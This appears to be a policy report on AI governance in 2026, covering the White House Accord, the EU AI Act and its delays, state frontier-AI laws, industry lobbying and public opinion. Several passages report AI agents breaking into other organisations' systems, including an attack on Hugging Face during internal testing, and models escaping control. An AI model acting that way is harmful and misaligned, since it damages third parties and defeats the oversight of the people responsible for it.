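On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk endorsed the essay.

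Amodei's proposals follow from the reasoning behind the February rewrite. If Anthropic would lose too much by slowing down alone, it has to persuade its rivals to slow down with it. Evaluators inside the companies could also supply the evidence about competitors that its remaining promises require. But coordinating the pace of progress is much harder than admitting evaluators. Within days, as ETV Bharat reported, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. One large company that keeps going can restart a race. Competitors who agree to slow down may also break competition law, so they would probably need a government's help.

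Employees have also put pressure on the companies, in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". A letter can't bind an employer, but employees are often the only people who can see whether a company is keeping its word. Anthropic's new policy makes some use of this. Most staff can read the unredacted risk reports, they can report violations anonymously, and the company promises not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. But staff can't be relied on to hold a company to its promises, because many own shares and believe in the work. In 2023, OpenAI's employees sided with Altman against the board.

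### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* names the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and he ordered federal agencies to adopt it the same day.

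The accord is two pages long and describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, particularly for dangers involving cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
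3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same things.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

Outside audits would improve on the 2023 commitments, which nobody was assigned to check. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. Companies can therefore choose lenient auditors. Before 2008, sellers of mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated those securities, and the ratings turned out to be far too generous.

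The accord is weaker in one respect than the companies' earlier promise in Seoul not to deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below a threshold. It commits them to finding and fixing problems, but sets no level of danger at which they must stop. All six signatories are American, so the accord does not bind foreign competitors, whom American companies often cite as a reason not to slow down.

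The accord's terms may still become law. The signatories accepted that this might eventually make sense, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering it. The order Trump signed the same day also gave officials 60 days to propose a federal definition of super intelligence, which any law on the subject would need.

### How the companies do on the three tests

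AI companies have restrained themselves in advance more often than would be expected if they acted strictly out of self-interest. Anthropic added safeguards against biological weapons before anyone had used its models to make one, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. But Anthropic described the cost of its safeguards as reasonable, and it moved the more demanding ones into its recommendations for others. As far as the public record shows, no developer has yet given up a large and lasting commercial advantage for safety.

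AI companies have done better at correcting harm after it happens, at least when the harm has been limited and easy to trace. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, which many companies would have been tempted to hide.

Whether the corrections last will depend on how much they burden the companies. OpenAI's pause is temporary, so the lasting parts of its response are the repairs and the tighter limits on internet access, which will slow its researchers every day. Anthropic gave up its pledge when it faced the prospect of a serious sacrifice. The White House commitments of 2023 formally remain in place because the companies never withdrew them, even after the government cancelled President Biden's executive order on AI from the same year. This is weaker evidence of durability than it seems, because a company has no reason to withdraw a promise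 that nobody enforces.

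## What legislatures have done about AI

By December 2026, the European Union and three American states had passed laws aimed at developers of frontier AI, while Congress had passed none. Most of these laws take effect in stages, so a legislature can pass strict rules years before anyone has to follow them.

### The European Union

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by use, banning a few uses and imposing heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as hiring and lending. It had no specific rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament and national governments were still negotiating when ChatGPT came out 19 months later, and they added a chapter on such models. The EU's slowness helped, because a law passed in 2021 would have lacked specific rules for the most important development in the field.

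The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024) entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages until August 2027. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

For the first year, the Commission could not punish anyone who ignored these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models and order changes, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could face a fine of €1.2 billion.

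The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 on its AI safety team and 34 on regulation and compliance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

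The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the office had asked how companies used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored models after release. In early November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which their agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

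Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but she still lacked an overall picture. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and Virkkunen said companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. This is worse than the usual problem of a firm knowing more than its regulator, because a reporting duty is of little use if the company hasn't noticed the incident.

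Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers a model that a company is still testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules do not apply during testing, but would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. If courts accept this reading, the Commission can act after an escape but may struggle to make a company prevent one.

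Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the European Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, though these might not begin until January. The Commission confirmed only the requests for information.

### Europe postpones its rules

The EU delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties while another part of the Act was coming into effect. On 19 November 2025 the Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the final text on 16 June. The national governments followed on 29 June, and the law took effect on 27 July, as Garrigues notes in *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. The high-risk duties would have begun six days later.

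The Omnibus moved the duties for uses such as hiring and lending from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the technical standards companies needed were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise those companies. This is a reasonable defence, since a company can hardly follow a standard that doesn't exist yet. But the EU set the original timetable and chose the length of the delay.

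The delay also lets more systems avoid the requirements after they take effect, because a system already on sale by then is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. For example, a company that starts selling software for screening job applicants in November 2027 can still sell new copies in 2030 without meeting the requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Under the original timetable, the same software would have had to comply from its first day on sale. Companies update most software often, so the number of exempt systems will probably fall over time, but the exemption gives companies a reason not to improve old systems.

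The Omnibus also loosened some smaller rules. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough; they only have to take measures to support this. But the Omnibus kept the Commission's powers over general-purpose models and added a ban on AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse.

The EU's ban on non-consensual AI-generated nudes is a good example of correction after harm. The Commission's original proposal did not include it. Around the turn of 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok produced large numbers of sexualised images of real women and children, and legislators added the ban within months. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that it took effect on 2 December, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. On the same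 day, the Commission asked app stores and other services what they were doing about apps that make such images. European institutions can evidently act on AI within a year when victims are easy to identify and hardly anyone will defend the product.

### American states and their shrinking bills

California nearly enacted a much stricter AI law than any now in force in the United States. In 2024 state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Early drafts would have created a new state regulator and let the attorney general sue a careless developer before anyone was hurt. Legislators removed the regulator and narrowed the power to sue. The version they passed still required outside audits and a way to shut a model down, and it barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

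Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, when a small model used in a hospital or a power grid might be more dangerous than a large one used for something trivial. His objection has some force, but a bill that covers some dangerous models can still be worth having even if it misses others.

A year later he signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53. *California governor signs landmark AI safety law* (Nolan, 2025) describes the law's main duties as disclosing safety protocols and protecting whistleblowers. Large developers must also report serious incidents to the state. An earlier draft would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but legislators cut that requirement. SB 53 does not forbid releasing a dangerous model.

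New York scaled back its RAISE Act in a similar way. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the ban on release and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

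Illinois then went further than either with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 and which takes effect in January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places extra duties on developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million. From 2028, these large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, whose fee can't depend on the result. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

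The auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own published safety framework, not whether that framework is strict enough. The law therefore makes some voluntary commitments binding, but companies still write them. A company can weaken its framework by publishing the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California has a similar rule, so in February 2026 its law did not stop Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause.

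The Illinois definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophe, which means a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers the theft of a model, or loss of control over one, if someone is hurt. An incident that hurts nobody generally counts only if the model deceives its developer to get around controls and thereby materially increases the risk of catastrophe. If the law had been in force in July 2026, OpenAI might have been able to argue that the attack on Hugging Face did not qualify.

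The fines are small too. The maximum for a first violation in Illinois is $1 million, which a company with annual revenue of $40 billion takes in about every 13 minutes. A European fine of 3% of revenue would cost the same company $1.2 billion. But state officials can also embarrass a company or make it give evidence, and these may be more serious threats than the fines.

California's latest AI law, SB 813, was much weaker by the time it passed. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes a January version that created a state commission on AI safety. In a later draft, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the commission would have published minimum standards and more demanding ones for auditors to use. The law Newsom signed on 9 September has no commission. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires an existing agency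 to decide by 2028 how auditors can earn official recognition, and states that no developer has to hire an auditor. The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a bill that sets up a state registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reports. The registry could be useful in combination with other laws, such as the one in Illinois that will require competent auditors in 2028.

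Legislators in the three states estimate that those states account for about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). Few developers would build a separate model for the other 47 states, so Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard. Competition between places for investment usually weakens regulation, but companies can't escape these laws by moving their offices, because they still want to sell in California and New York.

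### Congress and the president

In 2025, while states were passing these laws, the House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium, a margin that makes it hard to argue that Congress wanted no regulation of AI.

President Trump then tried to limit state AI laws by other means. In December 2025 he ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sought comments on a statement that federal law already overrides some state AI rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or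 Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so these measures depend on judges agreeing that the state law conflicts with the constitution or a federal statute.

Pressure can lead a state to weaken an AI law even without a court ruling. In 2024, Colorado passed a law to prevent discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions about people. Legislators postponed it, and then xAI and the Justice Department sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one that relies mainly on telling people when AI is involved. The lawsuits may not have been decisive, since the law already had critics within the state.

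Preemption of state mortgage rules before the 2008 crisis removed a safeguard without replacing it, but a law that preempts state rules can also replace them with national ones. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, circulated in June 2026. The draft combined national safety rules with a three-year block on state ones. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the bill covers only models above the same 10^26 threshold. The bill would stop states from adding duties for developers on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting.

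On 19 November Trahan proposed floor preemption instead. If federal law required companies to report an incident within 72 hours, for example, floor preemption would replace one state's 15-day limit but leave another state's 24-hour limit in place. Ordinary preemption would apply the 72-hour limit everywhere.

Companies would then still face different rules in different states. At a debate in December, the industry representative Matt Schruers argued that inconsistent rules are especially expensive for small businesses. This is a fair point about AI laws in general, but hardly any small business trains a model of the size the FRONTIER Act covers. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replied that states need to be able to respond to new risks. He objected to the three-year block because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States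 Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

The most important part of the FRONTIER Act may be an emergency power. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". No American official clearly has that power today. The proposed power is still weaker than the one Frances Kelsey used against thalidomide, because the commerce secretary would need evidence that a catastrophe was close, while Kelsey needed only doubts about the company's evidence.

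The elections of 3 November 2026 changed the prospects for all these bills. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further, with a bill that would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists.

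A majority is not enough to pass such a bill over opposition, however. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, four more than the Democrats have. To override a Trump veto, they would need two-thirds of each chamber, or at least 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate. A federal law before 2029 will therefore probably need either Trump's signature or the votes of many Republicans.

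### Whether the incidents of 2026 led to new rules

Governments had corrected problems with other technologies only after a visible failure, so they might have been expected to act after the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026. Many officials responded, but mostly by asking questions.

| Official response | Connection with the incidents | New binding rule by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
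| European Commission questions to OpenAI and Anthropic | Asked about the incidents directly | No, but it was enforcing an existing law |
| FTC inquiry into AI companies | Began before OpenAI disclosed its role | None known |
| Senate inquiry led by Josh Hawley | Concerned the attack on Hugging Face | None |
| New York City Council hearing | Dealt with AI risks more generally | None known |
| Australian inquiry | Followed incidents that reached Australian systems | None known |
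| Bills in Congress on AI agents and shutdown powers | Some responded to the incidents | None passed |
| White House Accord | Followed the incidents | No, because it is voluntary |

An official confirmed the FTC inquiry to Reuters on 30 September, two months after OpenAI's disclosure, but Axios reported that it had started earlier. The inquiry therefore shows that regulators were already interested, but not that the attack prompted them.

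McNerney introduced SB 813 in 2025, before the attacks. He cited recent warnings about AI agents when Newsom signed it after them, but the law does not bind any developer. The Illinois law came a few days before the attack on Hugging Face. In November the Commerce Department issued a binding rule on AI, but it restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres and was unrelated to the incidents.

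Congress acted much faster over thalidomide, when it revived a struggling drug bill and passed it within three months. In 2026 it also had a bill to work from, since a draft of the FRONTIER Act had circulated five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. One likely reason the act did not pass is that nobody had died. The companies had also begun repairing the damage, and the president opposed strict rules. The response to the bank failures of 2023 had been similarly weak.

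The incidents may still lead to legislation. Even quick laws usually take longer than five months, and the new Congress had not yet met. Incoming committee leaders have promised hearings on how AI companies disclose safety incidents. In November, House members from both parties formed a group to examine such incidents and help write bills. The attacks may matter because they gave these legislators examples that voters can understand.

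### Regulated early, or loosened before anyone tested the rules

The next table separates passing a law from enforcing it.

| Law | Final approval | When its main duties apply | Enforcement by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules on general-purpose models | 2024 | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Requests for information, no known fine |
| EU rules on high-risk systems | 2024 | December 2027 or August 2028 | Not yet possible |
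| California SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | No known fine |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025, amended in 2026 | January 2027 | Not yet possible |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Not yet possible |
| California SB 813 | September 2026 | Agency's work due by 2028 | No developer has to take part |

Optimists can point out that governments regulated AI much sooner than most earlier technologies. The AI Act entered into force 20 months after the release of ChatGPT, whereas the lag was 14 years for social media and 51 for leaded petrol. Counting from ChatGPT favours the optimists, since Nick Bostrom had published a widely read warning about advanced AI in 2014. But even a ten-year lag, counted from that warning, would be fairly quick, and legislators acted before any catastrophe.

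The emphasis on disclosure is also defensible in the early stage of Collingridge's control dilemma, because rules that make companies describe their tests and report accidents cost little, are easy to revise, and give legislators the knowledge they need to write better ones. States also seem to be building on one another's laws, since Illinois added the audits that California had cut.

Pessimists can reply that governments began to weaken their AI rules before the rules took effect. Congress waited eight years to loosen Dodd-Frank, but the Commission proposed to delay the AI Act's high-risk duties less than 16 months after the Act entered into force, before those duties had applied to anyone. The EU took more than three years to turn its original proposal into law but only eight months to pass the Omnibus, although that was a much smaller task. Colorado replaced its AI law before the law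 took effect. So neither the EU nor Colorado could know from experience whether the rules it weakened worked.

The two readings mostly describe different rules. Governments postponed or weakened rules on everyday uses such as hiring and lending, where mistakes are serious but can usually be corrected. Rules on the most capable models have survived and spread to more places, which is the better outcome if the main concern is catastrophe. But the American versions survived partly because legislators had removed the provisions that could have blocked a model's release, so their survival is weak evidence that strict rules would last.

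Of these governments, only the EU already has both strict powers over frontier models and the right to use them. Using them could provoke US retaliation. After the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". The Commission also has to rely heavily on what developers tell it. An open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check companies' claims about their tests and computing power, and to be ready to remove models from the market.

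Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that pressed the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably shape the years that followed. After four months, the Commission had sent several rounds of questions but had not announced a formal case.

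## Who shapes AI rules, and what the public wants

Legislators in California and New York dropped their strictest AI rules, and the EU postponed many of its own. AI companies had asked for changes like these. That alone doesn't prove the companies got their way at the public's expense, because other people wanted some of the same changes, and legislators can agree with a company for good reasons.

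### How companies influence AI policy

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, an early study of industry influence on AI policy, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. The experts worried mainly that this influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favored some goals too heavily over others.

| Channel | Experts who raised it | How it works |
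|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer debate towards some problems and away from others, or set the default ways of measuring and regulating AI |
| Advocacy | 13 | Companies and trade associations lobby legislators |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies direct research or promote particular researchers, who then influence officials |
| Information management | 9 | Companies choose which facts about their technology to release |

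The experts came from universities, government and civil society rather than industry. The numbers are counts of the experts who mentioned each channel, and they don't measure how much that channel changed any law.

Agenda-setting is the hardest channel to detect, because a company no longer has to ask for its approach once that approach is the default. For example, Illinois legislators may have had practical reasons for having developers audited against their own safety frameworks, but companies had already adopted those frameworks.

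Wei and colleagues cite research by the watchdog group Public Citizen, which found that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and that industry organisations hired 85% of them. These figures may count a lobbyist who occasionally raises AI the same as one who works on nothing else. According to federal disclosures, OpenAI increased its lobbying spending from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, when Meta spent more than $24 million on lobbying on all subjects.

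### What companies tell regulators

When an American agency proposes a rule, it usually has to invite and consider public comments. Unlike private meetings, these comments leave a record. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has warned of "information capture", in which well-funded participants gain an advantage by submitting more technical material than anyone else can handle.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten federal agencies. They started with 13,698 comments and removed duplicates and anything shorter than two pages, which left 2,664. They then used AI models to find the sources each comment cited, and checked samples of the results by hand.

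Businesses supplied less evidence than most other organisations. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations included 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mostly on websites.

Trade associations, however, cited legal sources about three times as often as businesses did. Because they often speak for the same companies, counting only the comments that companies send under their own names understates how many legal sources the industry supplies.

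More than half of the organisations cited their own work at least once, but 38 of the 779 accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Ten of the 38 were businesses and 13 were civil society groups. A few organisations may be filling the record with their own evidence, but they come from several sides of the debate.

Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for information capture. But citations are a poor measure of an information advantage. A company can describe its own unpublished tests without citing anything, and the regulator may have no way to check the description. The study also doesn't measure how the comments affected regulators. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research by Susan Webb Yackee and others, who found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite Alexander Love (2026), who found that in about two-thirds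 of cases where agencies cited a comment, they did not change the binding text in response.

### When influence becomes capture

A company has access if officials listen to it, but it has captured them only if it turns policy against the public interest. Wei and colleagues stress that some industry involvement is desirable because regulators need technical expertise. A critic who suspects capture can compare the law with what companies requested, but must also ask who else wanted the change, whether officials had their own reasons for it, and whether it harmed the public.

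The EU's AI Act is a good test, because companies fought hard over its rules on general-purpose models.

| What companies wanted | What the EU did |
|---|---|
| In 2022, OpenAI argued that its general-purpose model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system | It gave general-purpose models a separate set of duties |
| In 2023, Mistral wanted the law to regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves | It imposed binding duties on model developers, with fines |
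| In July 2025, more than 40 European chief executives asked for a two-year pause | It postponed the high-risk duties by 12 or 16 months, but the duties on general-purpose models began on time |

Companies got some of what they wanted, but they lost the argument that matters most for frontier AI. The postponement looks most like regulatory capture, since the chief executives asked for a delay and the Commission proposed one four months later. But Sweden's prime minister had also called for a pause, and the technical standards really were late, so the evidence doesn't establish capture. Whether the delay harmed the public depends on how well the rules would have worked without those standards.

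Counting how many of a company's requests legislators grant can exaggerate its influence. If they grant six of ten but would have made four of those changes anyway, the company influenced only two. The count also misses the structural power of business, which can keep a rule from being proposed at all.

### AI companies on both sides of the 2026 elections

Small groups organise most easily when their members share the same goals, but AI companies want different things. In the 2026 congressional elections, people and companies in the AI industry funded two opposing political networks. According to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), Anthropic gave half of the $80 million that Public First Action, one of the two networks, had raised. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports the spending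 and early results.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Prominent donors | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman; the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates it backed who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

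The win rates are misleading, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Contested races are better evidence of what the money achieved. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost his Democratic primary for Congress in June, although Public First spent $15 million for him and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who also wrote state AI laws, won House seats in November with Public First's help. Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million on a South Carolina Senate race that its candidate unexpectedly lost.

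Both networks concentrated on primaries. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the networks spent $50.7 million on primaries and put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Leading the Future thought primary money did more to shape candidates' approach to AI policy, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. The attack on Bores may also have frightened legislators whom the group never opposed, an effect that spending totals don't measure.

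It also hurt the group. After Bores lost, Brockman faced protests from OpenAI's employees and cancelled a planned second donation of $25 million. Another major donor, Ron Conway, said he would not give again. The group also spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, but he later backed state AI rules that its donors opposed.

Still, the group that wants less regulation has the easier task, because bills are hard to pass in Congress. As NDTV Profit points out, even a little access can help a determined opponent stop or weaken a bill.

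### Can safety rules protect the companies they regulate?

Some AI companies have asked for regulation. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to a Senate committee that the government license the most capable models. Dickinson is suspicious of such requests. He argues that large technology companies present their own practices as "best practices", knowing that smaller competitors will struggle to follow them. Officials who lack expertise then rely on those companies for advice.

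In "Anti-Regulatory AI", Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge (2025) fear that talk of safety will replace binding rules, which is almost the opposite of Dickinson's concern that rules will be too demanding for newcomers. Tran and colleagues summarise the paper as showing that technical claims about AI safety can redirect oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies.

Groups other than AI companies might also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that teachers, lawyers, health care providers and others whose incomes AI threatens could press a central regulator to protect them from competition.

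Each of these concerns fits some laws better than others. If audits and reports cost a developer $5 million a year, they would take a quarter of the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million, but less than 1% of the revenue of a company that earns over $500 million. Illinois requires audits only from developers with revenue above $500 million, so Dickinson's objection is weak against that requirement, though it would be much stronger against a licence that every developer needed. Yew and Judge's concern fits the White House Accord and California's voluntary scheme for auditors.

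The companies' behaviour gives mixed evidence on whether strict AI rules mainly protect incumbents. If they did, OpenAI's president would have had less reason to fund a campaign against them. But Anthropic is also an incumbent, and it funds the other side. People who accuse others of seeking regulatory capture can also have their own interests. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some of these accusations, including those made by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

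### What Americans say about AI rules

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, although the size of the majority depends on the question. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from that year.

| Poll | Sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | 1,005 registered voters | How fast is the use of AI moving? | 59% too quickly |
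| CBS News/YouGov, September | 2,051 adults | What should companies do about the speed of AI research and development? | 55% slow down or stop |
| Quinnipiac, September | 1,202 adults | Should companies stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", continue, or move faster? | 77% slow down or stop |
| AP-NORC, September | 2,140 adults | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast |
| The Economist/YouGov, October | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% too quickly |

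CBS and Quinnipiac conducted their polls within ten days of each other but got results 22 points apart. Quinnipiac asked about a slowdown that had a purpose and an end, which probably explains much of the difference. In the CBS poll, 12% of respondents wanted companies to stop, compared with 30% in Quinnipiac's.

Democrats were more worried than Republicans in every poll that published results by party. Between 54% and 59% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast, but only 41% of Republicans in the CBS poll wanted companies to slow down or stop.

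The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 don't seem to have changed public opinion much. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63%, almost the same as AP-NORC's 64% in late September. The pollsters asked different questions, so the comparison could miss a small change.

Americans also want more regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 53% of Republicans. In a Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred careful development to a race with countries like China. They agreed much less about who should oversee AI, with 28% choosing the technology industry, 26% the states, 24% Congress and 11% the president.

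Respondents in ordinary polls rarely hear the case against regulation. Researchers at the University of Maryland presented arguments on both sides before asking about specific proposals. Between 59% and 69% found the arguments against regulation convincing, such as the claim that caution would hurt innovation, while between 77% and 84% found the arguments for it convincing. After hearing both sides, 79% supported requiring AI programs that make important decisions about people to pass a government test before use.

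This is direct evidence that the public supports restraint in advance, across party lines. In the Program for Public Consultation's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 82% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans nationally favoured such a test. Four in five respondents also wanted a new federal agency for AI. But the test covers uses such as hiring and insurance claims, where the EU has postponed its rules. These answers therefore don't show whether people would support a limit on training frontier models.

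AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that, in a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. The institute advocates AI safety measures. A choice between two options can also make the moderate one look more popular than it is, but the 70-point margin over no regulation is hard to attribute to wording alone.

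### How much AI matters to voters

A politician can safely ignore a large majority if few of its members vote on the issue. In NBC's exit poll in November 2026, 23% of voters called data centres (large buildings of computers that run AI) "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Voters were more concerned about the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue.

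The combined figure of 56% makes the issue look like a higher priority than it is, because a voter can call many issues major. In a more informative poll by Marquette University, Wisconsin voters strongly opposed data centres but ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

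Voters approved 40 of 41 local ballot measures to restrict data centres. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) draws on an August 2026 survey that asked 1,000 adults why they opposed data centres in their communities. Environmental damage was the most common reason, at 28%, followed by quality of life at 15%. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry.

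These votes are therefore weak evidence that people want rules on frontier models. A town that blocks a data centre to protect its water supply does nothing about the dangers of a model that runs elsewhere, and the developer may build in another state. If enough towns did the same, they could slow AI as a side effect by limiting computing power.

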